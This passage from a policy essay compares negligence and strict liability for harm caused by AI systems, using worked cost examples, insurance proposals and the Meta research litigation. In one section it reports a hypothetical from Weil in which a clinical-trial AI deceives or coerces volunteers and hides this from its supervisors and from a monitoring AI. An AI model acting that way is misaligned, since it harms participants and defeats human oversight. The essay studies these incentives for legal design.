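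| AI LEAD Act | Introduced | Harm from a defect or carelessness | Depends on the route | Victim or attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced | Breach of duty | Usually no | Attorneys general |

Most of the laws that have passed penalise breaches of duty, while most of the American bills that would change who pays for an injury have failed or stalled. These include an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability and a Rhode Island bill to make them strictly liable. Compensation in the United States therefore still depends mainly on negligence and ordinary product liability. Britain has no AI liability statute, and Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* predicts that contracts will remain the main way businesses there divide responsibility. This does not help a supplier that has no contract with the developer.

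A standing duty gives victims some indirect help. If a developer violates SB 53, the penalty goes to the state, but an injured person can cite the violation in a negligence suit. California courts presume negligence when a defendant's violation of a statute causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. The presumption would be less useful to most victims of AI, because SB 53 was written to prevent catastrophes, and a developer would argue that a single death or a forged document doesn't qualify.

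Published documents may be more useful. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor agents live, that is good evidence that monitoring is feasible and that the developer thought it necessary. Audit reports could show that the developer failed to monitor them, although developers can redact these reports to protect trade secrets and security. Such a report would give a claimant like Walters a better chance of showing which precaution the developer had skipped.

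Some advocates would write both kinds of protection into one law. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. It proposes a statutory duty to take reasonable precautions, public results from safety tests on how chatbots treat minors, and a clear route to court when a child is hurt. Ramakrishnan likewise thinks negligence law needs government or independent checks before release.

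A right to sue is also worth little against a company that cannot pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects its technology to remain in use under licence. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this problem by allowing a deployer to be held liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent. This would not have helped the supplier if the purchasing agent's developer had also become insolvent, because the deployer was the bankrupt customer.

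## Which rule makes a developer spend more on safety?

If a developer can afford to pay for any harm it causes, negligence and strict liability should in theory make it spend the same amount on safety, though they give it different incentives about how much risky business to do. If a disaster could cost more than the company is worth, negligence can make the developer spend more on safety than strict liability would, up to a limit. Most of this follows from a model of accidents that the economist Steven Shavell published in 1980.

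### Care and activity

Suppose a developer spends an amount *x* on care when it releases an AI system, mostly on testing and monitoring. The chance that the system causes harm is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, and *H* is the size of the harm in dollars. The expected cost to society is the cost of the care plus the average harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

This total is lowest at the point where one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

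Strict liability makes the developer pay *H* whenever the harm occurs. The developer's expected cost is then also *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Negligence leads to the same choice if the court sets the standard of reasonable care at that level. A developer that meets the standard pays only for its care. This always costs less than falling short, because the expected damages would exceed the savings on care.

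But even a careful developer's system will sometimes do harm. Under strict liability the developer pays for that remaining harm, while under negligence the victims bear it. Suppose each new customer for the AI purchasing agent requires $1,000 of testing and monitoring, and the agent still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of forging a document that costs a supplier $1 million. The remaining harm averages $1,000 per customer, so each customer's total cost is $2,000. Under negligence, the developer would take on a customer who brings in $1,500, because it keeps $500. Under strict liability it would turn that customer away, and society would be $500 better off.

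Economists call this the activity level, as opposed to the level of care. Ramakrishnan gives the usual example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find a careful driver negligent for choosing that route.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil thinks AI development has the same problem on a much larger scale. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that negligence law examines a developer's precautions but not its decision to build a dangerous system. Some harm will come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a victim may be unable to name any precaution the developer should have taken.

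Strict liability also gives developers a reason to invent new precautions. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) says that negligence only requires developers to follow well-established safety practices. In terms of the model, courts will often set the standard too low because they can't tell how much safety another dollar would buy, and the developer will stop spending once it meets the standard. A strictly liable developer saves money whenever it finds a better way to reduce harm, even if no court has heard of the method. Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they don't have to decide what a reasonable AI laboratory would have done.

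Van der Merwe and colleagues, whose article Weil was answering, partly agree with Weil. They accept that strict liability gives developers an especially clear reason to do more than regulations require, but they think negligence liability can do this too, because courts give weight to industry standards.

### Can release itself be negligent?

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil has misread negligence law. A court can find a company negligent for carrying out an activity at all, if the activity was unreasonably dangerous even when done carefully. In Lance v. Wyeth (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In Bolton v. Stone (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial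 risk, they shouldn't play there.

Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer that released a dangerous model and then argued that nobody could have predicted its behaviour. That argument might even lead to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish outrageous conduct. He found no case of dangerously misaligned behaviour in which an AI developer had made this argument. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

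He seems right about the law, and his reply works well for a model that nobody should have released. It works less well when the release was reasonable but the developer then does too much business with it. To hold the developer liable for selling to the $1,500 customer, a claimant would have to show that this one sale was unreasonable although the product as a whole was worth selling, and courts don't examine sales one at a time. Once a court accepts that the release was reasonable, a careful developer can run ten thousand or ten million copies of the agent without paying for the forgeries that care could not prevent.

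### Benefits the developer does not collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers bear all the costs of their models when they collect only some of the benefits. Suppose the $1,500 customer and its trading partners would gain $700 from the agent beyond what the customer pays. The total benefit is then $2,200 against a cost of $2,000, so the sale is worth making. A strictly liable developer would still refuse it, because it would lose $500. Ramakrishnan expects these outside benefits to be especially large for foundation models because they have so many uses. He thinks liability has probably already driven some useful vaccines off the market.

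One traditional answer is that a business that can't pay for the damage it causes should close. An English judge said roughly this in Powell v. Fall (1880), a case about a steam traction engine whose sparks set fire to a haystack. Liability also affects how a model behaves once it is on sale. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user asks about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever somebody used the answer for self-harm, it would train the model to refuse far more often than is good for its users. In another example, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and steals all the cryptocurrency in someone's wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for that theft.

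Weil and Shavell both argue that governments should reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, and still make developers pay for the harm. Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies, and Weil sees no need to add a hidden one by letting developers impose their risks on other people. In theory this is the best arrangement. With a $700 subsidy, the developer would make the sale that is worth making and still turn away a customer whose purchase benefits nobody else. Under negligence, it would make both sales.

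Ramakrishnan replies that the subsidy would have to be very specific to work. A developer with a large general grant still has good reason to make its model refuse the question about medicine, since refusing removes a liability and doesn't reduce the grant. Only a payment for answering that kind of question would help, and no legislature is likely to set up such a scheme.

This reply is persuasive for advice and information, where the same answer helps most people and harms a few. It is less persuasive against strict liability for forgery. A purchasing agent helps nobody by forging documents, so training it never to do so takes nothing useful away from the developer's customers. Ramakrishnan largely accepts this and is open to strict product liability for egregious malfunctions. He and Weil are therefore closer on cases like the purchasing agent than their general positions suggest.

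Another way to protect the benefits is to limit strict liability to disasters. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has drafted a model state bill that does this. It would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm. Liability would be joint and several, so victims could collect the full amount from any developer involved, and that developer could then claim a share from the others.

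Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability for dangerous capabilities, partly because it is hard to decide which capabilities count as dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid is plainly dangerous, but one that finds flaws in complicated software can help both attackers and defenders. The bill mostly avoids this problem because it bases liability on how much harm occurred, not on what the model can do. But it applies strict liability to the harms most likely to bankrupt the developer.

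### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages it might owe. Damages beyond its assets do not deter it, because it cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability gives the developer no reason to avoid the more dangerous release if it is more profitable, since either disaster would bankrupt the developer.

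He gives a more detailed example, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes or do nothing. A catastrophe would cost society $200 billion, but the developer could lose only its $5 billion. The expected loss to each is that amount multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe.

| Safety spending | Risk of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
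|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off if the developer spent $200 million. Under strict liability it spends $10 million, because that amount minimizes its own costs.

Now suppose the rule is negligence and the court expects $50 million of care. A developer that complies pays $50 million and owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. If it ignores the standard, its best option is to spend $10 million and accept a 1 percent chance of losing everything, for a total expected cost of $60 million. So it complies, and the expected cost to society falls by almost half. Negligence works better than strict liability here because only negligence gives the company a way to survive the disaster. Ramakrishnan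 adds that a company's lawyers can use this argument when they press managers to follow best practice.

The advantage has a limit. If the court expects $200 million of care, complying costs $200 million and ignoring the standard costs only $60 million, so the developer ignores it and spends $10 million on safety. A judge who demanded the $200 million that is best for society would therefore get less safety than one who demanded $50 million. Better drafting would not solve this. The developer can always hold its expected cost to $60 million, so no rule that only takes the company's money after a disaster could make it spend more than that.

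Even the $50 million result depends on how courts treat causation. Half of the catastrophes that happen when the developer spends $10 million would also have happened if it had spent $50 million. If it had to pay only for those its lapse caused, its expected damages would fall from $50 million to $25 million. Ignoring the standard would then cost it $35 million in total, less than the $50 million cost of complying, so it would no longer comply. Ramakrishnan defends relaxed causation rules for the sake of victims, but his argument about insolvency also depends on them.

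In theory, judgment-proof companies might also take too much care. Money spent on safety is money that victims could otherwise have claimed, so care is effectively cheaper for a company that expects to go bankrupt. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, agrees with Shavell that this effect matters little when a disaster is unlikely. In the example, it would change none of the developer's costs by more than $250,000.

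It is less clear how many real developers are in this position. Given the same four options, a company with more than $30 billion would obey the $200 million standard. One with more than $37.5 billion would spend $200 million even under strict liability, because it would have enough to lose, although it still couldn't pay for the whole catastrophe. Trout puts the net assets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the hundreds of billions of dollars each. Younger companies own much less, but their investors would also lose the value of the future business, so a start-up with few assets and a high valuation may behave more like a rich company. The insolvency argument for negligence is therefore strongest for small developers, and for disasters so large that even Alphabet could not pay.

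Van der Merwe and colleagues would deal with the problem through regulation. A standing duty does not depend on whether the company could survive a disaster. If a regulator was certain to detect a developer that skipped the $200 million programme, and could fine it $150 million, skipping the programme would cost the developer $210 million. The developer would therefore comply under either liability rule. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would allow a fine of that size for a company with sales of $5 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference. The regulator would also have to know that the $200 million programme was the right one to require.

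### Punitive damages after a near miss

Weil agrees that ordinary damages can't deter a developer from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it. He proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages when an AI does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse.

In his example, an AI that runs a clinical trial has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors and another AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 of them, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

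The advantage of punitive damages in near-miss cases is that a company with $5 billion could pay them. Their effect on its safety spending depends on how often near misses happen and reach a court. Suppose that, in the $200 billion example, the court in a near-miss case awards the expected harm that remained after the developer's precautions. That would be $2 billion if the developer had spent $10 million on safety, and $200 million if it had spent $200 million. If every release led to such a case, the developer would spend $200 million. If one release in ten did, it would spend $50 million. If one in a hundred did, it would spend $10 million, the same as with no punitive damages.

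Courts could increase the awards to make up for the near misses that never happen. Multiplying the awards by ten would restore the $200 million of spending in the one-in-ten case. But multiplying them by a hundred in the rarest case would bankrupt the developer no matter how careful it had been, which would bring back the original problem. Weil lists a shortage of warning shots among the main limits of his approach, although he sees no strong reason to expect a shortage.

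Weil conceded a further problem in an online comment. Companies might work hard to prevent small, visible failures while doing little about the catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could train its agent never to deceive clinical-trial volunteers without changing whatever made it willing to deceive people. Weil would therefore base the award on how much the precautions that prevent the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. This is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to estimate a relationship that researchers don't yet know how to measure. Weil replies that regulators have to make such estimates too, and earlier, before a failure has revealed anything about the system.

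Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which claimants could seldom prove in AI cases. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but not the constitutional limit on excessive awards. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will meet that limit. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation, though he notes that some precedents support high multiples.

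### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would make the developer pay for the risk every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer, or its own investors, agreed to back it. Trout explains that companies have to be forced to buy this cover, because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against damages it would never pay.

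Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance cover in total. If the developer in the $200 billion example had to carry that much, and its insurer could see its precautions and set a fair premium, the developer would spend $50 million on safety even under strict liability. A $2 billion policy, the minimum that Trout suggests, would leave its spending at $10 million. The developer would spend $200 million only if it had to carry more than $32.5 billion of cover, which the market does not offer.

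For larger risks, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers and charge them a compulsory fee based on the risk each one poses. The fee can reflect the full $200 billion even though nobody could collect that sum from the developer afterwards. In the example, with one release a year, the annual fee would be $200 million for a developer that took the most care and $2 billion for one that spent only $10 million on safety. That difference would be enough to make the developer choose the $200 million safety programme.

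The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. To encourage honesty, it would score their answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and answers that prove more common than the group predicted are rewarded. Weil doubts that taxing AI risk is practical, because nobody can see how much risk each of a laboratory's actions adds. The same doubt applies to these fees. The scoring method also rewards only sincerity, which doesn't help if the experts are all wrong.

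The cost of insurance also affects whether strict liability is worth having. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it makes insuring against injury much more expensive but adds only a little safety. This is a good objection where customers are the likely victims and pay for the insurance through higher prices. It is weaker where the victim is an outsider like the supplier, which never bought the agent.

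### Insurers as monitors

An insurer that will have to pay for a disaster has good reason to inspect the company that might cause it. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and sets premiums partly by what the inspectors find. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks AI developers could have something similar. His case rests less on insolvency than on other reasons developers may spend too little on safety: they are racing for market share, their safety research also helps their rivals, and their founders tend to be overconfident. An insurer could correct some of this even at a company rich enough to pay its own damages.

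Trout warns against requiring many companies to carry modest insurance for all sorts of AI harm, because insurers would compete on price, mostly wait to see what claims came in, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. He would instead require only a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes that the policy could not exclude. He would also forbid them to use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because then no outsider would check their work.

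Private insurers probably would not sell such policies at first. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Those prices suggest that insurers would mainly be charging for their own uncertainty, so a developer that cut its risk from 1 percent to half a percent would save little on its premium. Trout proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, under a government threat to make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly if they don't. Mutuals have a good record of preventing losses, since members pay for each other's accidents and watch each other closely.

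Insurers have more reason to improve safety under strict liability than under negligence. Courts judge negligence largely by what the rest of the industry does, so a single insurer covering every leading developer could keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low. It would help the worst companies catch up but would gain little from research that raised the standard for everyone. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm whether or not the developer was negligent, so it would benefit from anything that reduced the risk of harm. Trout thinks the difference may be smaller in practice, because an insurer whose customers must keep buying would not lose their business if the risk fell.

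Compulsory insurance would also weaken the insolvency argument for negligence. With $20 billion of well-priced cover, the developer in the $200 billion example would spend $50 million on safety under strict liability. It would spend the same under negligence, whether the court expected $50 million of care or $200 million. Strict liability would then not reduce spending on safety compared with negligence, and it would still make the developer pay for the risk of each extra release.

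## Which rule rewards a developer for looking for faults?

Unlike other safety spending, testing and monitoring produce evidence. A developer that reads its agents' logs may stop a forgery, but the same logs can help a supplier prove that an earlier forgery came from that developer. If monitoring exposes the developer to more liability than it prevents, a developer that considers only its legal costs will prefer not to look. This can happen under both strict liability and negligence, for different reasons.

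### An audit that doesn't pay

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified the problem for companies that are strictly liable for their employees' crimes. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, built a general theory of corporate liability around it. In their main example, if the firm doesn't monitor its staff, five employees break the law and the authorities catch one in five. If it does monitor, three break the law but the authorities catch half, partly because they can subpoena the firm's records. The firm therefore expects one penalty without monitoring and one and a half with it, so no penalty, however large, would persuade it to monitor.

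The same thing can happen with an AI model. Suppose a model already in use has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm over the next year. Victims could trace that harm to the developer 30 percent of the time. For $1 million, the developer can buy an audit that would find the flaw in time to prevent half the harm. But the audit would also leave test results and logs, which would let victims trace the other half to the developer 80 percent of the time.

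Without the audit, the expected harm is $10 million and the developer expects to pay 30 percent of it, or $3 million. With the audit, the expected harm is $5 million and the developer expects to pay 80 percent of it, or $4 million, plus $1 million for the audit. The audit lowers the total cost to society from $10 million to $6 million but raises the developer's own cost from $3 million to $5 million, so a strictly liable developer would skip it. Multiplying the damages by ten would widen the gap, because the developer would then expect to pay $30 million without the audit and $41 million with it.

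This result depends on the numbers, because the developer would pay for the audit if it raised the chance of tracing harm to less than 40 percent, or if victims could trace all the harm without it. Arlen and Kraakman accept that ordinary strict liability works where wrongdoing is easy to detect. It also works for precautions that prevent harm without exposing any, such as better security at a drug warehouse or a limit on what a purchasing agent can spend.

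Arlen and Kraakman wrote about deliberate wrongs by employees, though they thought the basic structure would also suit unintentional ones. They argue that monitoring helps largely because people behave better when they expect to be caught. Monitoring can't deter a flaw in a model, so an audit is worth its cost only if it lets the developer fix the flaw. After the fix, strict liability gives the developer no reason to tell anyone about the harm already done.

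### Discounts and higher penalties

One solution is to discount the penalty for a flaw that the developer finds, fixes and reports. If the developer pays only 30 percent of the usual penalty, its expected liability after the audit falls from $4 million to $1.2 million. The $1 million audit brings its total cost to $2.2 million, which is less than the $3 million it expects to pay if it does nothing, so it audits.

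However, the developer would still release too many models. It bears only $2.2 million of a total cost of $6 million, so it would release a model that earned it $3 million.

Arlen and Kraakman would solve both problems by raising the penalty for companies that don't look for faults. In their combined regime, a company that monitors, investigates and reports properly still pays a penalty equal to the harm divided by its chance of being caught, while one that neglects these duties pays much more. In the audit example, the penalty would be 1.25 times the harm for a developer that audited and 3.33 times the harm for one that didn't.

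| Expected cost | No audit | Audit | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To society | $10 million | $6 million | |
| To the developer, ordinary strict liability | $3 million | $5 million | No audit |
| To the developer, penalty cut to 30 percent | $3 million | $2.2 million | Audit |
| To the developer, combined regime | $10 million | $6 million | Audit |

Under the combined regime, the developer's costs match society's, so it audits and releases only those models that are worth their full cost.

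A company that has found a flaw must also expect to lose more by hiding it than by reporting it. If hiding the flaw cut the chance of tracing it from 80 percent to 20 percent, the penalty for hiding it would have to be at least five times the harm. The simple discount would fail in that case because it works only if the chance of tracing a hidden flaw is above 24 percent. Arlen and Kraakman criticised the US sentencing guidelines on similar grounds. They calculated that reporting and cooperating might only halve a large company's fine, so the company would gain by reporting only if the authorities had at least an even chance of finding out anyway.

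A liability rule should often reward monitoring and reporting separately. If a company had to do both to get any credit, it could lose all of that credit because one employee hid a problem, and it might decide that monitoring was pointless too.

Combining strict liability in tort with Slabe's proposed offence of failing to prevent AI harm would roughly create this regime, because a laboratory would pay damages whether or not it had been careless, but would pay a fine as well only if it had.

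The main difficulty is estimating how likely victims are to trace the harm, because nobody has good figures for AI. Arlen and Kraakman reply that the higher penalty doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is high enough and the duties are clear. A court could also ask whether one further check would have been worth its cost, instead of designing the ideal monitoring programme. That seems manageable for an obvious omission, such as never reading the logs. But the developer also has to be able to pay the higher penalty, and $333 million would bankrupt many start-ups.

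### Why negligence can punish knowledge

In theory, a negligence rule avoids the problem that Arlen and Kraakman describe. If courts expect a reasonable developer to carry out the audit, a developer that does so pays $1 million and owes nothing for the remaining harm. A developer that skips the audit expects to pay $3 million, so developers have a financial reason to audit.

Negligence rewards a developer only for standard tests that courts expect it to run, and it can penalise the first company to try a new one. Suppose the audit uses a technique that no other developer has tried. A developer that skips it isn't negligent and pays nothing, while one that runs it spends $1 million and may get an ambiguous warning. If that developer keeps selling the model and somebody is hurt, the warning is evidence that it knew of the risk. Ramakrishnan points out that such evidence can expose a company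 to punitive damages as well as compensation. A company that has seen a worrying result may also have a strong incentive not to investigate further.

Under no-fault liability, a developer has to pay whether or not it was careless, so it has no reason to avoid evidence of carelessness. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* sees this as a major advantage and thinks it is especially important for AI, because there are no good standards yet for what a careful developer does.

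Ramakrishnan replies that strict liability would at most partly solve the problem. Evidence that a company knew of a danger would still expose it to punitive damages, and would probably lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish those awards, but he thinks that would have a serious drawback, because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

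He also argues that strict liability "magnifies" the cost to a company of evidence that its product causes harm. When victims don't have to prove fault, proving causation may be enough to win. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model was used. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers, the usage logs might provide that proof. Strict liability therefore gives the developer a reason to publish the weights, even though that is more dangerous. Negligence gives it the same reason, but the developer also has to worry that a jury will find the choice careless.

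The answer depends largely on how easily victims can trace the harm. The commenter has the better argument in the purchasing example, because the supplier already has the forged confirmation, so strict liability gives the developer little reason to avoid tests. Ramakrishnan has the better argument when an unidentified model carries out a cyberattack, but his example assumes that a jury might find it negligent to publish the weights. That is uncertain, because courts look to industry practice and many reputable developers publish theirs.

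### The Meta documents

The clearest recent evidence that companies restrict research for legal reasons comes from social media. In a lawsuit against Meta, school districts say that a 2020 company study called Project Mercury found causal evidence that Facebook harmed its users' mental health. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The filings allege that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the results (Carrier Management, 2025). Meta says it stopped the study because its methods were flawed, although a staff member privately insisted that the evidence was valid (HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*).

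A ruling in Washington, D.C., is much stronger evidence of a legal motive than these allegations, which do not show that Meta was worried about lawsuits. Judge Yvonne Williams found that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, specifically to limit the company's potential liability (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*). Attorney-client privilege normally keeps legal advice out of court, with an exception for advice that helps a client commit a crime or fraud. Williams applied this exception and let the District's attorney general use the documents. Meta disagreed, saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

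Other courts have been less willing to apply the exception. A federal judge in California refused to apply it to certain documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). In June, a federal magistrate judge ruled that messages in which Meta's lawyers urged changes to a slide deck were privileged (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media*, 2026). The D.C. Court of Appeals left Williams's ruling in place in July, but only because it found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had asked it to reverse the ruling. The Williams and June rulings both concern lawyers who wanted research changed, but they differ on whether that advice was part of a fraud.

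Bad publicity also gave Meta a motive to do less research into harm. In 2021, after the Wall Street Journal reported on leaked research about Instagram and teenage girls, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that Meta should do less of this work. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* quotes an email saying that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this". *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg asked senior managers whether Meta should stop researching harm to users' mental health altogether. Changing the liability rule would not remove this motive, and Ramakrishnan accepts that market pressure creates much of the problem independently of tort law.

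What a company learns can be used against it. At a trial in New Mexico in March 2026, prosecutors played recorded testimony from Zuckerberg and the head of Instagram to support their claim that Meta had failed to disclose what it knew about harm to children (Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri's words used against them in never-before-seen videos airing* (2026)). Because that claim depends on what Meta knew, the case is better evidence about the dangers of fault-based rules than about strict liability. The allegation that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o is different because the alleged cause is competition with Google.

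Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about keeping records. They argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability. They cite a study of nuclear operators by Decker and Rauhut, whose work with judges, lawyers and insurers supported the same conclusion for that industry. This is compatible with the evidence from Meta, because records help a company that acted on what it found but hurt one that found a problem and carried on. But a developer has to decide whether to test before it knows what the test will find or how expensive any problem will be to fix.

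### Required tests, credit and secrecy

The most direct remedy is to require the test. In the audit example, a strictly liable developer saves $2 million by skipping the audit, so a regulator certain to notice could make the developer do the audit by threatening a fine of just over $2 million. If the regulator had only an even chance of noticing, the fine would have to be more than $4 million. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that when a harm would be likely to bankrupt a company, authorities inspect the company's monitoring before anything has gone wrong.

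Ramakrishnan notes that regulators already push the makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products to test for dangers and disclose them. He says AI has no such regime, but this understates the duties now in force in the European Union. California's SB 53 does less than the EU rules to solve the problem, because a developer that fears what a test might reveal can leave that test out of its framework.

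Even a mandatory test can fail to improve safety if the company doesn't want to learn from it. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Serious safety problems persisted even though formal compliance procedures were in place. A regulator also can't require a test that nobody has invented.

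Credit for reporting can reward a developer for finding a flaw that no required test would have revealed. The credit should reduce the fine but not the victims' compensation. If the developer in the audit example paid only 30 percent of the damages, people who had suffered $50 million of harm would get at most $15 million. Texas's safe harbour avoids this problem because it covers only the state's penalties.

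Another approach is to keep the results out of court. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had given companies some form of privilege for their environmental audits. The details varied, but usually nobody could obtain the audit report or use it as evidence if the company promptly reported and fixed any violations. If a similar privilege kept the chance of tracing at 30 percent in the audit example, the developer would expect to pay $2.5 million with the audit and $3 million without it, so it would audit.

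Arlen and Kraakman still consider privilege a poor solution. The authorities can't use a privileged audit against the individuals responsible, and must spend money to discover what the company already knows. Privilege also encourages companies to spend money on privileged audits when other monitoring might work better. And because fewer cases would be traced, making the company bear the full cost of the harm would require a much larger penalty in each case, which increases the risk of bankruptcy.

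A narrower rule would let the authorities use the results against anyone except the company that produced them. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would trust prosecutors to ignore what they had just learned. Secrecy has a further drawback for AI, because other developers' models may have the same flaw. A developer might be reluctant to warn the others if it could lose the privilege by sharing the result.

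### Evaluators who can publish

A developer could also let outsiders look for faults. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation, where software makers must document their work thoroughly enough for regulators to audit it. They argue that this has reduced uncertainty about liability without stifling innovation.

Arlen and Kraakman are more doubtful about outside monitors. Companies often withhold information that outsiders need, such as the details of prices and supplier negotiations that would reveal an antitrust violation. A company can also quietly persuade its monitor to search less thoroughly or cover something up, even if the monitor's contract rewards it for reporting problems.

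A developer would find it harder to hide information from evaluators who had the same access as employees, and harder to cover up their findings if they had the right to publish without its approval. Evaluators might still soften their criticism to keep their access. The developer would also need to remove trade secrets and dangerous technical details from the reports, and it might be tempted to remove embarrassing findings too.

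Hiring outsiders also doesn't make a company report what its own staff discover. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that the government could pay rewards to people who report wrongdoing, as American law did in the 1990s for tips about insider trading. An AI law could similarly reward an engineer who reports a flaw the company has hidden.

On legal grounds alone, a developer has little reason to invite evaluators in. A published report of a flaw can help victims prove causation and knowledge, and the developer is not guaranteed any reduction in liability for having allowed the evaluation. This supports Ramakrishnan's case for giving government bodies or neutral experts the power to ensure that developers investigate their models' risks properly, so that the decision no longer rests with the developer's lawyers.

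## What happened in other industries under each kind of rule?

The arguments about liability and incentives rest mostly on theory, but factories, chemical plants and medical device makers have been subject to some of these rules for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Strict liability probably makes companies somewhat more careful, though some also try to shift the risk to a business that can't pay damages. The evidence is strongest for safety inspections and weakest for compliance programmes. None of these studies measured how liability changes safety spending at AI developers, so applying them to AI requires judging how closely developers resemble the companies studied.

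### Toxic spills under strict liability

The most direct comparison of strict liability with negligence comes from American laws on polluted land. A federal law, usually called Superfund, makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst sites, and states have their own laws for the rest. Twenty-seven states imposed strict liability for these clean-ups in 1987, and 40 did by 1995. The others required proof of negligence.

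*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) used these differences to test whether strict liability made companies more careful. The paper had no data on companies' safety spending, so it counted the people injured in chemical spills at plants in each state from 1987 to 1995.

Alberini and Austin found that strict liability went with fewer injuries once their model accounted for the fact that states with bad spill records were more likely to adopt it. Before any adjustment, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as states with similar industry and a negligence rule. Allowing for lasting differences between states shrank the gap to about 40 percent, and the tendency of states with bad records to adopt strict liability explained much of it. Among the states that had adopted strict liability, injuries fell by about 10 percent over five years.

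The study's result changes direction depending on the statistical method, so it warrants some caution. A state that changes its law after an unusually bad year would probably see fewer injuries afterwards even if the new law had no effect. Federal strict liability also applied in every state throughout the period, so the study measured only the additional effect of state laws.

A similar effect seems plausible for AI harms that are fairly common and easy to trace, such as forged payment confirmations. But the improvement in spills was gradual, and developers now replace their models within months. Rare disasters are a bigger problem. Chemical plants injured enough people each year for researchers to see a trend, whereas a country could go decades without an AI catastrophe whether its liability rule was good or bad.

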